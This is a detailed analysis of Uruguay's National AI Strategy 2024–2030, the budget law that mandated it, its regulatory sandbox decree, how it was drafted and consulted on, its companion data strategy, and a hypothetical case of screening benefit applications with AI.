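# Uruguay's National AI Strategy 2024–2030 and the Law Behind It

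## What the 2023 law asked AGESIC to do

The National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of Uruguay 2024–2030 is the Uruguayan government's policy for developing, using and regulating artificial intelligence in the public and private sectors. AGESIC, the state's digital government agency, led the drafting, and a committee of public bodies approved the text in November 2024. UNESCO and CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, gave technical support. The Gobierno de Uruguay's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial del Uruguay 2024* reports that more than 300 people contributed. AGESIC wrote a National Data Strategy alongside it. The legal basis for both strategies is Law 20.212 of 6 November 2023, a budget law. Its article 74 covers AI and data, and article 75 covers regulatory experiments.

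AGESIC's full name translates as the Agency for the Development of Electronic Government and the Information and Knowledge Society. It belongs to the Presidency of the Republic, so it answers to the president rather than to a ministry. The United Nations Development Programme's history of the agency (UNDP (2025)) dates its founding phase to 2005–2009, followed by a period of building capacity inside the state, another of services for citizens, and, from 2020, one of health emergency and digital transformation. By 2023, new digital tasks usually went to AGESIC. In Law 20.212 alone, Parliament also directed it to develop a national cybersecurity strategy and advise the Ministry of Public Health on technology, and empowered it to sign agreements for completing the national population register.

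An accountability budget law (*Rendición de Cuentas*) is the yearly law in which the government accounts for past spending and amends the budget. Governments often add largely unrelated provisions. In the official text of the 2023 law from Presidencia de Uruguay, article 1 approves the accounts for 2022, with a deficit of about 86 billion pesos in budget execution. Long tables of civil service jobs and pay follow. Article 72 lists the equipment a motor vehicle must carry, and article 73 orders public bodies to publish maps of their boundaries. The provision on the AI strategy comes right after article 73.

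Uruguay already had a narrower AI strategy, AGESIC's *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial para el Gobierno Digital* (2020). The version that the agency put out to public consultation covered only the public administration's use of AI to improve services and internal processes, not companies building AI for private customers. AGESIC staff from technology, law, sociology and medicine wrote it after studying Canada and Italy, which had also concentrated on government use. Its nine principles are purpose, the general interest, human rights, transparency, responsibility, ethics, added value, privacy by design and security. Under these principles, public bodies should make available the algorithms and data behind a system, and human beings should resolve any ethical dilemma it raises. The four pillars are governance, capacity building, responsible use, and AI and digital citizenship, and one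 of the targets was to train every body of the central administration.

### Article 74, clause by clause

The article first tasks AGESIC with designing and developing a national strategy for data and AI, based on international standards, in the public and private spheres. The inclusion of the private sector is the large change from 2020. Parliament didn't name the standards, but AGESIC's web page on the subject, *Inteligencia Artificial y Datos*, lists UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, with its accompanying readiness review (RAM), and the recommendations of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The article also provides for one strategy covering both data and AI. AGESIC wrote two and aligned them, which seems a fair reading, since the article prescribes no format.

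Under Article 74, AGESIC must "design and develop" the AI strategy, but the article does not mention implementation or monitoring. Four articles later, the same law tasks AGESIC with developing a cybersecurity strategy, promoting its implementation and monitoring it. On a strict reading, AGESIC could satisfy Article 74 by producing a good document.

AGESIC must act jointly with the URCDP, the personal data regulator, on any part of the strategy that involves personal data. The second paragraph lists the principles AGESIC must base the strategy on: equity, non-discrimination, responsibility, accountability, transparency, auditing and safe innovation, with respect for human dignity, the democratic system and the republican form of government. It also includes the principles of Law 18.331, the data protection law. These principles bind the strategy but create no direct duty for a bank or ministry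 that uses an AI system, although Law 18.331 already applies to both when they process personal data.

The third paragraph sets the article's only deadline. AGESIC had 180 days to present Parliament with a report recommending how to regulate AI by law, with the aims of ethical development, protecting human rights and encouraging innovation. The fourth paragraph allows but does not require AGESIC to set up working groups, advisory committees and other channels for consulting the public sector, companies, universities and organised civil society.

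Under the article's last paragraph, AGESIC makes specific recommendations to public and private bodies on developing and implementing "the aforementioned" AI systems, and on supervising compliance. This is poorly drafted, because the article has not mentioned any AI systems before then and does not define them. It is also unclear whether AGESIC itself supervises compliance or only recommends how others should. The paragraph sets no sanction for ignoring the recommendations.

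Article 74 assigns no money for the AI strategy, though other articles in the same part of the law do fund what they create. Article 69, for example, creates 26 posts in the Presidency and sets out, to the peso, how to pay for them. AGESIC had to rely on its existing budget and outside support to develop the strategy. Parliament also didn't set a deadline for the strategy, name the body that should approve it, or require a later review.

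Parliament passed a much stricter text than the one it received. The two provisions were articles 65 and 66 of the government's June 2023 bill, which Presidencia de Uruguay published.

| Point | Government bill, June 2023 | Law 20.212, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the strategy | Responsible data management and accountability | International standards and a list of principles |
| Regulation of AI | AGESIC promotes regulatory initiatives | AGESIC reports to Parliament within 180 days |
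| Recommendations to public and private bodies | No provision | AGESIC makes them |
| Technical committee for regulatory experiments | Advises before a project starts | Must give a favourable report |
| Detailed rules for experiments | No provision | AGESIC sends a draft within 90 days |

The important change is in the second row. Under the bill, AGESIC would have promoted whatever regulation it thought fit. Parliament instead required the agency to submit its recommendations to the legislature within a time limit.

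### Regulatory experiments under article 75

A regulatory sandbox, which the law calls a controlled testing environment, lets a company or public body test a new technology for a limited time under supervision, with some rules relaxed if necessary. In its statement of reasons for the bill, Uruguay's government argued that the country had no rules for such tests and that its innovators would fall behind those in countries that had them.

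Article 75 requires AGESIC to propose measures to promote innovation, particularly sandboxes. Each project needs a favourable report from a technical committee, which must include AGESIC, the URCDP and every public body with specific competence. The applicant must submit operating protocols, oversight arrangements, a data protection impact assessment, a plan for handling possible harm, a time limit, and a list of the rules affected and any exceptions it wants. AGESIC then decides on the conditions and exceptions in a resolution that gives its reasons.

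AGESIC had 90 days from promulgation, until 4 February 2024, to send the executive a draft of the detailed rules. The executive issued the rules by decree on 2 December 2025, 22 months after that deadline, with a change of government in between (Presidencia de Uruguay, 2025). The decree includes no date for AGESIC's draft, and the law set no deadline for the executive, so it is unclear whether AGESIC was responsible for the delay.

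The decree creates a permanent committee of four: AGESIC in the chair, the URCDP, the Ministry of Industry, Energy and Mining, and the national research and innovation agency, ANII. The public bodies responsible for a sandbox join the committee while it considers that sandbox. The committee has 60 working days to report, which can be extended by 30. No sandbox may last longer than two years. Companies, universities, civil society groups and individuals can request a sandbox but need the backing of the competent public body. AGESIC must publish a list of every initiative the committee has assessed, with its results.

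The decree handles exceptions somewhat differently from the law. Article 75 left the decision to AGESIC, but under the decree the competent public body grants the exception and bears full responsibility for it. AGESIC cannot approve the sandbox without that body's resolution. No exception may breach a statute or the constitution, so in practice a sandbox can relax a decree or a technical regulation, or use a flexibility that a statute already allows, but it cannot suspend the data protection law. This cautious design narrows what innovators can hope for, but it is probably the only lawful one, since a decree cannot authorise anyone to disregard an act of Parliament.

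The decree also extends the scheme to "data spaces", which are shared arrangements for reusing data held by the state and others. Article 75 does not mention them. AGESIC is to agree with the other bodies involved on full or partial funding for projects, but the decree does not specify an amount.

### The Strategic Committee and the report to Parliament

The Strategic Committee for AI and Data approved the AI strategy. AGESIC created the committee under article 74, though the law does not mention it, and publishes its objectives, membership and minutes on the web page mentioned above. In slides for a 2025 presentation, AGESIC describes it as a public-sector committee and lists it among the actions taken under article 74, along with the report to Parliament, the joint drafting of the strategies and the Observatory of AI in the State.

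Companies, universities and civil society could take part in the drafting through dialogue tables and consultation, while approval stayed within the state, as is normal for government policy. The committee's legal standing is a weaker point, because it rests on a clause about working groups and advisory committees, and nothing in article 74 obliges a ministry to carry out what the committee approves. The published minutes are therefore useful to outsiders as a record of which public bodies took part and what they agreed to.

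AGESIC delivered its report, *Recomendaciones para una regulación de la IA*, to Parliament in June 2024. Article 74 does not say when the 180-day deadline started, so it is unclear whether AGESIC met it. If the period began at promulgation, it ended on 4 May 2024 and the report was late. If it began on 1 January 2024, when the law took effect, it ended on 29 June and the report was on time or at worst a day late. The second reading seems more likely to be right, because article 75 expressly counts its own deadline from promulgation and article 74 does not.

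The law made the report part of the strategy, and its advice on regulation was meant to serve that strategy. Legislators nevertheless received the report about five months before the strategy was approved.

Parliament asked for recommendations on "legal regulation" but did not promise to legislate. By the time of the December 2025 decree, a year and a half after the report, Uruguay had no general AI law, and the government was still describing the aims in article 74 as guidance for an "eventual future regulation" of AI.

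### A budget law and an agency instead of an AI law

In 2023, Parliament gave an existing agency, AGESIC, a planning task instead of passing a separate AI act or setting up a regulator with powers over public and private users. Article 74 largely gave legal backing to work AGESIC had already begun. In the statement of reasons, the government conceded that AGESIC had broad powers over digital transformation but none specifically for an AI strategy. The agency was already working on strategies for AI, data and cloud computing, and the government argued that its decisions would carry less weight without a legal mandate. Participants discussed the AI strategy at AGESIC's first dialogue table on 28 June 2023, more than four months before the law passed.

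There is a reasonable case for this approach. The bill became law in under five months, and AGESIC had staff, contacts across the state and a previous AI strategy to build on. The Open Government Partnership's *Informe de resultados del IRM* (2025), a review of Uruguay's transparency commitments for 2021–2024, found that many officials in charge of commitments considered AGESIC's support key to fulfilling them. Eighteen of the 29 commitments were complete or substantially complete. This evidence concerns coordinating open government, not supervising AI, but article 74 mostly requires coordination. Waiting also had some value, because generative AI was changing quickly in 2023 and a detailed statute might have become outdated.

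One objection is that the mandate was part of a budget law, which gives legislators hundreds of other things to argue about. In *Discurso Dip. Prof. Lilián Galán Rendición de Cuentas 2022*, Galán (2023) explained that the Frente Amplio, then in opposition, would vote against the bill as a whole because of the government's record on living standards and public policy. Uruguayan legislators vote on a bill in general before they vote on its articles, so we can infer little from that stance about support for the AI mandate. The mandate survived when the Frente Amplio took office in March 2025, and the new government issued the sandbox decree nine months later.

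AGESIC's independence is a harder problem, because it promotes AI in the state, helps public bodies adopt it and advises on how to control it, all from within the Presidency. Joint action with the URCDP should provide a check where personal data are involved, but when the two bodies act jointly or sit together on the sandbox committee, they are less separate than the text of the 2023 law suggests. The data protection law placed the URCDP inside AGESIC, though with technical autonomy, and AGESIC's record of an expert roundtable on institutions identifies Gonzalo Sosa as head of both the URCDP and AGESIC's legal secretariat.

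Law 20.212 gives AGESIC enforcement powers for cybersecurity, and Parliament could have given it comparable powers for AI but did not. Articles 78 and 79 impose cybersecurity duties on public bodies and on private ones in critical sectors. AGESIC can demand specific corrective measures and issue formal warnings, and it must send Parliament a list of offenders every six months. The weaker arrangement for AI is easy to defend as a first step towards a statute, and the duty to report to Parliament suggests that legislators saw it that way. Without that statute, a private company that disregards AGESIC's recommendations on AI risks no penalty under article 74.

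## How the strategies were drafted

AGESIC began revising its 2020 AI strategy in June 2023, before Law 20.212 required a new one. The work had five stages: diagnosis, proposals, sorting of the proposals, public consultation, and approval. The data strategy went through the same stages and shared the diagnosis and many of the meetings. For both strategies, AGESIC followed the Open Government Partnership's participation standards for national action plans.

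At a meeting of experts on 30 June 2023, Javier Barreiro, a former technology director of AGESIC who had promoted the 2020 strategy, argued that its successor should cover more than digital government. According to AGESIC's *Mesa de referentes calificados* (2023), he warned that this would mean examining the agency's own powers, an issue that had been one reason for keeping the 2020 strategy narrow. Article 74 of the law settled the question of scope in November by providing the wider mandate. AGESIC had already held at least five meetings, and it carried their results over.

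### Diagnosis

UNESCO designed its Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) to help governments apply its recommendation on AI ethics. A country works through a questionnaire on its laws, society and culture, science and education, economy, and technical infrastructure, and UNESCO then publishes a report with recommendations. RAM does not test particular AI systems.

CAF contributed a tool for analysing whether a state's institutions have the bodies and arrangements to govern an AI policy, carry it out and keep it going. This was useful because Barreiro had described governance as the unfinished part of the 2020 strategy. AGESIC also compared other countries' approaches.

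The diagnosis suited the AI strategy better than the data strategy. AGESIC's *Estrategia Nacional de Datos del Uruguay 2030* acknowledges that RAM focused on AI ethics and covered data only where the two overlapped.

UNESCO's report on Uruguay came out in October 2024, when AGESIC's draft was already open for public comment, so people who commented in September did not have the published report. The drafters had UNESCO's advice earlier. *Estrategia de datos, Uruguay*, an undated set of slides by Lecot, the head of AGESIC's data and AI team, places the sorting of recommendations from CAF and UNESCO between February and April.

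### The dialogue tables

AGESIC collected proposals at "dialogue tables", meetings where participants split into small groups to discuss problems and then suggest objectives and actions. The first was a general table held on 28 June and 6 July 2023. Later tables brought together state officials, women in technology, IT companies and the creative industries. AGESIC's *Mesa de referentes de la Academia* (2023) and *Mesa de diálogo* (2023) cover two more, one for academics and one for entrepreneurs. Staff from UNESCO and AGESIC moderated two sessions on data. AGESIC also held discussion groups with children and adolescents, and Lecot's slides list three focus groups.

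Gobierno de Uruguay counts seven roundtables, with more than 300 people from over 40 state bodies, 45 private organisations and 11 civil society organisations, along with universities and other groups. These totals are rough. AGESIC gives the same attendance figures in the data strategy, but as totals for both strategies' roundtables. The AI strategy's list of participants names 20 civil society organisations, not 11. Lecot had already counted seven roundtables by January 2024, so the totals probably leave out the creative industries roundtable of May 2024, which brought in eight of the 20. The list names only 38 private organisations and omits Globant and Pyxis, whose staff attended the roundtable for women in technology.

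Attendance was also uneven. The state insurer BSE had 16 people at the first general table, while all the organisations labelled as civil society had eight in total.

The published reports are more informative than the totals because most of them attribute each remark to a named person and institution. Participants could also correct the text before AGESIC published it. Outsiders can therefore see who asked for what, which is unusual for a government strategy, and can follow the disagreements.

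### Disputes over data, companies and authors' rights

Public bodies disagreed over access to data from the start. At the first roundtable, recorded in AGESIC's *Mesa de diálogo "Inteligencia Artificial"* (2023), Marcos Israel Cúneo of the national human rights institution argued that public bodies should combine their data only when indispensable. He also wanted humans to supervise any decision that might violate someone's rights. Ana Erosa of BSE, the state insurer, asked for freedom to use data according to need. Her colleague Verónica Salaberry complained that strict rules put BSE at a disadvantage against international companies.

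IT companies called for easier access to data at a dialogue session for their sector on 3 October 2023. According to AGESIC's *Mesa de diálogo Sector privado TI* (2023), Sergio Podestá of the software firm Wais said that the public health provider ASSE held data that local companies could use to train models but could not obtain. Carlos Mariño of Mega 6 wanted legal restrictions on access removed and a regulator, possibly AGESIC, to supervise the exchange of data.

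Under the final AI strategy, AGESIC and other bodies are to create incentives for the state, companies, universities and civil society to share data, and to promote access to private datasets in ways that respect privacy and existing rules. This is the direction companies wanted, though the strategy does not remove the legal limits that Mariño wanted lifted.

It was harder to settle how strictly to regulate companies, and the companies themselves disagreed. Adolfo Vacarezza of IWTG said that the state had to exercise control because it could not rely on private goodwill. His firm had promoted voluntary audits, and he suggested that the government help pay for them. At the expert meeting, Agustina Pérez Comenale, a lawyer for software companies, agreed that regulation should cover the private sector. She added that companies would find it hard to disclose how their algorithms work without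 better patent protection. Juan Pablo Pignataro of Antel, the state telecommunications company, argued that the company should not face tighter limits than its private competitors just because the state owns it. AGESIC's summary of the meeting supports regulating both the public and private sectors and balancing regulation with innovation, but it does not specify how far regulation should go.

The dispute over authors' rights came late, at the creative industries roundtable that AGESIC held on 14 May 2024. AGESIC had already begun sorting the earlier proposals, and it reported to Parliament on regulation about a month later. In AGESIC's *Ágora de las industrias creativas* (2024), Maxi Suárez of the authors' society AGADU proposed that creators should be able to decide whether their works may be fed into AI systems. Felipe Correa of the Universidad de la República wanted fair royalties for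 those whose work is used. Lys Gainza, who coordinates the culture ministry's creative industries department, warned that Uruguay could lose advantages if it had too many national rules. Gabriel García of Montevideo's photography centre thought that new technology in creative work should be understood rather than regulated, although he accepted that some ethical and legal matters needed improvement.

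Participants also disagreed about labels. María Balsa, an intellectual property consultant, said that people can easily remove the digital marks that identify AI output and that marking human-made work would be more useful. Correa, who spoke after her, expected nobody to use a label saying a work involved no AI. He proposed detailed declarations of AI use, modelled on the black octagons on food packaging that warn of excess salt or sugar.

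Javier Mazza of the Universidad Católica doubted that local regulation would have much effect and thought the real fight was international. That is a fair point about models that foreign companies train abroad, but Uruguay can still set the rules for its own arts prizes, and two of the five groups asked that entrants declare any use of AI.

### Who was missing

Some of the criticism came from participants. One creative industries group wanted younger people in the discussions. In AGESIC's *Mesa de diálogo Colectivo Mujeres IT* (2023), the software tester Agustina Olivera asked AGESIC to include people with disabilities. AGESIC responded to some gaps, organising the tables for women in technology and for IT companies partly because of what had come up at earlier meetings.

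Trade unions are the clearest omission from the AI strategy's list of participants, which includes Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and several business associations. Yet participants at several tables worried about jobs, and one creative industries group wanted the union confederation PIT-CNT on a working group about copyright. Unions had little visible part in writing the strategy, but they can influence how the state carries it out, because it provides for later discussions on employment with business chambers and workers' organisations.

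State officials had ample opportunity to contribute, and they mostly asked for practical help. AGESIC's *Aportes de la Comunidad IA* (2023), which covers a meeting on 22 August 2023, lists requests for a guide to applying data protection rules, a shared platform for AI and data, and a regulator. One group suspected that some of the rules it wanted already existed and that officials did not know about them. Two of the four groups had nothing to add on human rights and ethics.

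### From proposals to a draft

Lecot's slides schedule the sorting for February to April 2024 and the feasibility work for April to June. From February to April, AGESIC also surveyed how public bodies were already using AI. The agency then examined the proposals with the institutions they concerned and wrote a first draft, so those institutions had a second chance to give their views before the public saw any text. Gobierno de Uruguay covers this stage in one sentence, which does not explain which proposals AGESIC dropped or why.

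The sorting changed how the material was organized. On the second day of the general table, participants had worked under six headings, one of which covered human rights, ethics, transparency and accountability. The final AI strategy has three areas of action: governance, capacities and sustainable development. Human rights and transparency appear mainly among its guiding principles.

Some proposals resemble parts of the final text. At the table for women in technology, Lucía Bustamante of the group Mujeres IT argued that people should always be able to deal with a human being, and the table adopted this as a proposed action. The final strategy requires the state's plan for adopting AI to consider alternative channels that keep services accessible to everyone. This is a weaker promise, since an alternative channel could also be automated. The resemblance doesn't prove that this table was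 the source.

In June 2023, Ana Tuduri of the civil society group Data Uruguay asked for measurable objectives and a responsible body for every measure. AGESIC postponed both to a Roadmap that it would write after the strategy.

### The public consultations

AGESIC published the draft AI strategy on the state's online participation platform on 16 September 2024, three months after the date planned in Lecot's slides. The consultation on the data strategy opened the day after the one on the AI strategy closed.

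| | AI strategy | Data strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | 16 September to 21 October | 22 October to 4 November |
| Length | 36 days | 14 days |
| Civil society organisations | 4 | 1 |
| Private organisations | 6 | 2 |
| Public or multilateral bodies | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 6 | 1 |
| Total submitters | 17 | 5 |
| Proposals | 28 | 11 |
| Separate contributions | 78 | 16 |
| Adopted wholly or partly | 63% (about 49) | 94% (15) |

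The 63% adoption rate is weak evidence of influence, because AGESIC divided the 28 proposals into 78 contributions and judged for itself which ones it had adopted. The figure combines full and partial adoption, and it counts a corrected word as much as a new safeguard. It also does not show whether AGESIC accepted more from companies than from civil society. AGESIC left about 29 contributions out of the text. It promised to use some of them in the Roadmap but did not say how many it rejected outright.

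AGESIC adopted 15 of the 16 contributions to the data strategy (94%), but they came from only five submitters, and that low turnout matters more than the high adoption rate.

The timing probably didn't help. The AI consultation closed six days before the general election of 27 October 2024, and the data consultation was still open on election day. AGESIC had originally planned to consult the public in June and finish by August.

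While the AI consultation was open, ministers and senior officials from Latin America and the Caribbean adopted a Montevideo Declaration on AI ethics. It is separate from the Montevideo Declaration of March 2023, which AI researchers from the region wrote and signed. Neither declaration is part of Uruguay's strategy.

### Approval

Convergencia Latina's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024) reported that the Strategic Committee approved the AI strategy on 27 November 2024, three days after the opposition won the presidential runoff. Public bodies under an outgoing government had thus adopted a plan that runs to 2030, leaving most of the work to their successors. One argument for finishing anyway was that the new government would inherit a complete text after almost a year and a half of meetings. Tuduri had also asked at the first table for a policy that would not depend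 on each government's approach.

The data strategy must have been approved after the consultation closed on 4 November 2024, but AGESIC's description of the final stage doesn't give the day or name the body that approved it. The data strategy links to the published AI strategy, so AGESIC probably finished the AI strategy first.

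## What the AI and data strategies commit the state to

Uruguay's AI strategy has one general objective, which is to use AI for sustainable development and inclusive growth while encouraging people to develop and use it ethically, responsibly and safely. It also sets out ten principles and three areas of action. The three areas contain 12 lines of action and 70 lettered actions, of which 20 are on governance, 18 on capacities and 32 on sustainable development.

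The 70 actions contain fewer than 70 distinct commitments because some overlap. Two actions in different areas commit the state to adapting the country's cybersecurity framework to AI, and another two commit it to a comprehensive training plan for state employees. In 33 of the 70, the leading verb is promote, encourage, strengthen, support or similar, so it will be hard to tell when the state has finished. Most of the others call for something that can be checked later, such as a plan, a study or a set of rules.

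### Principles without new duties

The ten principles are human wellbeing and sustainable development, democracy, dignity and human rights, equity, protection of personal data, transparency and explainability, accountability, reliability and security, responsible innovation, and participation by all interested parties. They cover both public bodies and private companies but create no new legal obligations. Their stated purpose is to specify the minimum measures and practices for meeting existing ones.

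Much of the wording sounds binding. For example, whenever an AI system makes or supports a decision, those responsible "must" ensure that a human supervises its results. But failing to do so would break the law only where an existing rule also requires human supervision. A court or regulator could treat the principles as the state's view of good practice, though it would not have to.

Companies are expected to follow the United Nations principles on business and human rights, under which they should avoid violating rights, look for and reduce possible harm, and provide a remedy when they cause harm. The state has the heavier duty of protecting people from abuses by private companies and by its own bodies.

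Human supervision is the most demanding of these standards and one of the least developed. The government did not specify what supervision should involve, particularly in high-risk systems, or define which systems are high-risk. None of the 70 actions deals specifically with human supervision of AI decisions. Supervision gives applicants little protection if officials approve every suggestion a system makes, and the equity principle does mention automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong.

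### Regulation and institutions

The government promised to look for gaps in the law and fill them with binding or voluntary instruments, following a risk-based approach in which rules become stricter as the possible harm from a system increases. The most concrete part of this promise is to define, by national consensus, which uses of AI are unacceptable because of their effect on people's rights, and to consider permanent or temporary bans, though it need not impose any. The government gave no examples of such uses and did not explain who would establish the consensus.

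In public security, the state is to seek a balance between innovation and civil and political rights. A general aim is not enough, because existing protection is weak. Uruguay's data protection law, the *Ley de Proteccion de Datos Personales* (Law 18.331, 2008), excludes databases kept for public security, defence or criminal investigation, though it restricts what the police and armed forces may process without consent to what their legal missions strictly require. The AI strategy adds no specific limit, including on facial recognition.

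The state also promised separate rules for sectors such as health, education, finance and the creative industries. Creators had asked in May 2024 for control over the use of their works. The state promised them a study of the gaps in intellectual property law, with rules to follow once there is a national consensus.

The most concrete institutional action is to develop the existing Observatory of AI in the State. A more important action is to adjust the powers of public bodies so that they can supervise AI properly and handle complaints. The government did not decide whether this means creating a new regulator, giving the URCDP more powers or dividing the work among sectoral regulators. Giving any of these bodies new powers over companies would normally require a law.

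The planned purchasing policy may be the most useful of the regulatory actions, because the state can impose conditions on its suppliers by contract without waiting for an AI law. The policy would apply the principles to AI that public bodies buy or develop. The government has yet to decide what suppliers must disclose and when a public body should refuse to buy. Audits will probably take longer, because the state is to develop ways of auditing systems where regulation requires it, and that regulation still has to be written. The state can also use audits to check whether organisations follow standards.

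### Infrastructure, skills, services and jobs

The remaining themes are mostly about spending and organisation.

| Theme | Most concrete action | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Computing infrastructure | A central AI infrastructure open to all state bodies | Capacity, cost and operator |
| Talent and retraining | AI content in all job-training plans | Minimum content and who checks it |
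| AI in public services | A diagnosis and an adoption plan for the public sector | Which decisions the state should not automate |
| Firms, research and open source | Incentives, programmes and training to help firms adopt AI, especially small and medium-sized ones | Amount of support and who qualifies |
| Employment | Studies of the effects on each sector, including gaps in labour rules | Help for people who lose their jobs |

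Uruguay already has a national supercomputing centre, ClusterUY, which has operated since 2018 and has more than 2,240 ordinary processor cores and 100,352 graphics processor cores. The government acknowledged that paying for more computing power is a serious challenge for an economy and national budget of Uruguay's size, so it also wants agreements that give Uruguayan users access to powerful computers abroad.

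The training plans build on a school programme on computational thinking and AI, which in 2024 reached 74% of pupils in the last three years of public primary education. New actions include teaching AI at every level of education, attracting more women to technology degrees and training legislators, judges and regulators.

The state is to set up a system of indicators for public services. The suggested indicators include AI adoption, efficiency, public satisfaction, service quality and new jobs, but not wrong decisions or complaints. An AI system that rejected people quickly and wrongly could do well on adoption and efficiency. Satisfaction surveys might reveal the problem, but they can easily leave out people who never received a service.

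The support for research includes multidisciplinary centres, networks of researchers and incubators for new firms. The state also wants to promote open-source AI, whose code anyone can inspect and adapt. Open-source AI might reduce the state's dependence on foreign suppliers, but someone would still have to pay for computers and maintenance staff.

### Highly capable general-purpose AI

The AI strategy does not specifically address the risks of highly capable general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks well. The government adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system, which is broad enough to include these models, so the ten principles apply to them. But no action in the strategy deals with risks such as a model that could help someone build a weapon or act outside its operators' control. Neurotechnology, by contrast, has its own paragraph in the principles and is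 listed among the subjects for sectoral rules.

The closest actions are in cybersecurity, where the state is to create specialised groups with universities and companies to detect threats from AI early and coordinate a quick response. It also wants technical guidelines for systems that can withstand attacks.

The purchasing policy could require test results before a ministry buys such a model, and the government could also address the subject in the strategy's planned midterm review.

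### What the data strategy adds

AGESIC gave the data strategy three broad aims: to make more data available for public decisions, innovation and growth; to protect people's rights while using data to address social and environmental problems; and to deepen the country's digital transformation. The strategy has seven principles and, by direct count, 59 actions, grouped under 12 lines in three areas: data governance, capacities and infrastructure, and the country's development.

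Some of the data strategy's actions are more precise than those in the AI strategy. Public bodies are to set up internal data committees that include the people in charge of transparency, data protection, information security and open data, along with a chief data officer, who decides how the body uses its data. An outsider could check whether a ministry has done this. AGESIC and other bodies are also to create a single public catalogue of the data the state holds, which would help researchers and companies because they cannot ask for data they do not know exists.

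One action in the AI strategy is to produce datasets for training models that reflect Uruguay's culture, institutions and population. For this, the AI strategy relies on the data strategy, which provides three main ways to obtain the material.

The first is open data, which anyone may reuse. A 2015 law already requires public bodies to publish some of their information as open data, and the national catalogue gives access to more than 2,500 datasets. The data strategy adds good practices for publishing data that AI developers can reuse.

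Public bodies can also share data they do not publish. A 2010 law requires them to exchange public information, and also private information if they comply with the data protection law. AGESIC intends to draw up a national interoperability plan so that their computer systems can exchange data more easily.

Data spaces would let several organisations share data under agreed licences, rules and levels of access. Under the December 2025 decree from Presidencia de Uruguay, public bodies, companies, universities and civil society groups can propose a data space to AGESIC, which may consult the sandbox committee. Proposals that involve personal data need a favourable opinion from the URCDP.

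Law 18.331 still bars organisations that share data in these ways from using personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. They need a law or the person's informed consent to pass data from one database to another. The public health provider ASSE could not, for example, hand patients' records to a software firm just because both had joined a data space. It might be able to share data that nobody can link to a patient. AGESIC also wants to develop the use of synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones, but these too need checks to ensure they reveal nothing about real people.

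### A hypothetical case: screening benefit applications

Suppose a ministry wants AI to screen applications for a cash benefit. The system would combine each form with data from other public bodies, estimate the applicant's need and the risk of fraud, and reject some applications automatically. AGESIC's *Recomendaciones sobre Transparencia Algorítmica* (2024), which is non-binding guidance for public bodies, mentions that some countries use automated systems to assess whether families qualify for benefits, and that this has raised concerns about bias.

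#### What already binds the ministry

The ministry would not need applicants' consent to collect data for its legal functions. It would still have to register the database, keep the data accurate and take suitable precautions, which can include assessing the effects on data protection.

Applicants would also have a right to an explanation in advance. According to the law firm Andersen's *Modificaciones a la Ley de Protección de Datos Personales*, since 1 January 2023 organisations have had to tell people beforehand about the criteria, the procedures and the technical solution if automated processing may lead to a decision with legal effects that significantly affects them. Previously, people could obtain this information only after challenging a decision.

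The main protection is in Article 16 of Law 18.331, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision with significant legal effects if it is based on automated processing that evaluates aspects of their personality, such as work performance, credit, reliability or conduct. People can also challenge a decision that assesses their behaviour based solely on such processing, and they can then find out the criteria and the program used.

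The fraud score would probably fall under article 16, because it measures the applicant's reliability. A simple check of income against a legal limit might not, since income is hardly an aspect of personality. It is also unclear how the article would apply if an official confirmed each rejection. The right to challenge applies when the automated assessment is the "only basis" for the decision, so the ministry could argue that the official's approval rules it out. The applicant could reasonably reply that the broader right in the same article still applies, because its wording does not include "only".

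If the system relied on wrong data, the applicant could request access to the data and then a correction. The ministry would have five working days to respond to each request. If it missed either deadline, the applicant could go to court, where the judge must normally call a hearing within three days. This procedure can correct the record, but it does not itself award the benefit.

The URCDP could inspect the system and demand documents and programs. For breaches of the law, it can issue warnings, suspend the database for five days, seek its closure through the courts or impose fines of up to 500,000 indexed units, an accounting unit that follows inflation. Since the 2022 reform, it can also set criteria and procedures for the automated processing covered by article 16, so it can regulate many automated decisions about people without waiting for an AI law. AGESIC's executive director sits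 on the URCDP's three-member council, but the other two members have fixed terms and take no instructions on technical matters.

Journalists and other outsiders could use Law 18.381 on access to public information to ask about the algorithms that public bodies use. According to AGESIC, this information is in principle public, subject to the law's exceptions. A ministry may not have to publish the source code if it can clearly explain the system's main features. If it cannot explain how the system works, it must give the reasons. People already use this law to ask about AI. *Resolución Nº 217/26* (2026), from the state technological university UTEC, concerns a request by Miguel Ángel Dobrich about its staff's use of AI chatbots and its policies on them.

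#### What the strategy only promises

The AI strategy promises several safeguards that are not yet in place. The purchasing policy could set conditions before the ministry signs a contract. Planned methods for assessing human rights effects could identify harm to disabled or older applicants, and an audit could test whether the system wrongly rejects some groups more often. The state also promised better ways to complain and other channels for people who cannot use the automated service.

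Until the state puts these into binding rules, the ministry could buy the system without an independent audit and still comply with the AI strategy's text. Critics could use the principle of human supervision to argue strongly against automatic rejections, but it would not give applicants a new legal claim.

### The promised Roadmap

The AI strategy's 70 actions do not assign tasks to particular institutions or set deadlines. The OECD's entry on the strategy, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024–2030* (2025), lists AGESIC as the body responsible for implementation and budget information as "not available". An obvious objection is that nobody can enforce a plan with these gaps.

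The government's Roadmap is to set deadlines, responsible institutions, specific targets and indicators for every part of the work. The institution leading each action must carry it out and report on its progress every six months through a public monitoring tool. There will also be a mid-term review to adapt the strategy to changes in technology. AGESIC made the same commitments for the data strategy, in nearly the same words.

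The government set no deadline for the Roadmap, and the list of its contents does not include funding. Keeping this work plan separate from the strategy is still reasonable, because the plan will need changing more often. The institutions doing the work would also write the six-monthly reports, and they face no penalty for reporting late or missing a target. The main sanctions would be public criticism and questions from Parliament, and both depend on AGESIC publishing the Roadmap and keeping the reports up to date. The mid-term review has no date either, though the midpoint of 2024–2030 is 2027.

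## What has been carried out, and what critics say is missing

By December 2026, Uruguay had an Observatory of AI in the State, rules for regulatory sandboxes and a new National AI Centre. There was no public evidence of the promised Roadmap. Work may be continuing, since a ministry can draft a plan or train its staff without announcing it. But the government had promised public reporting, and two years after approval outsiders still could not track each of the 70 actions.

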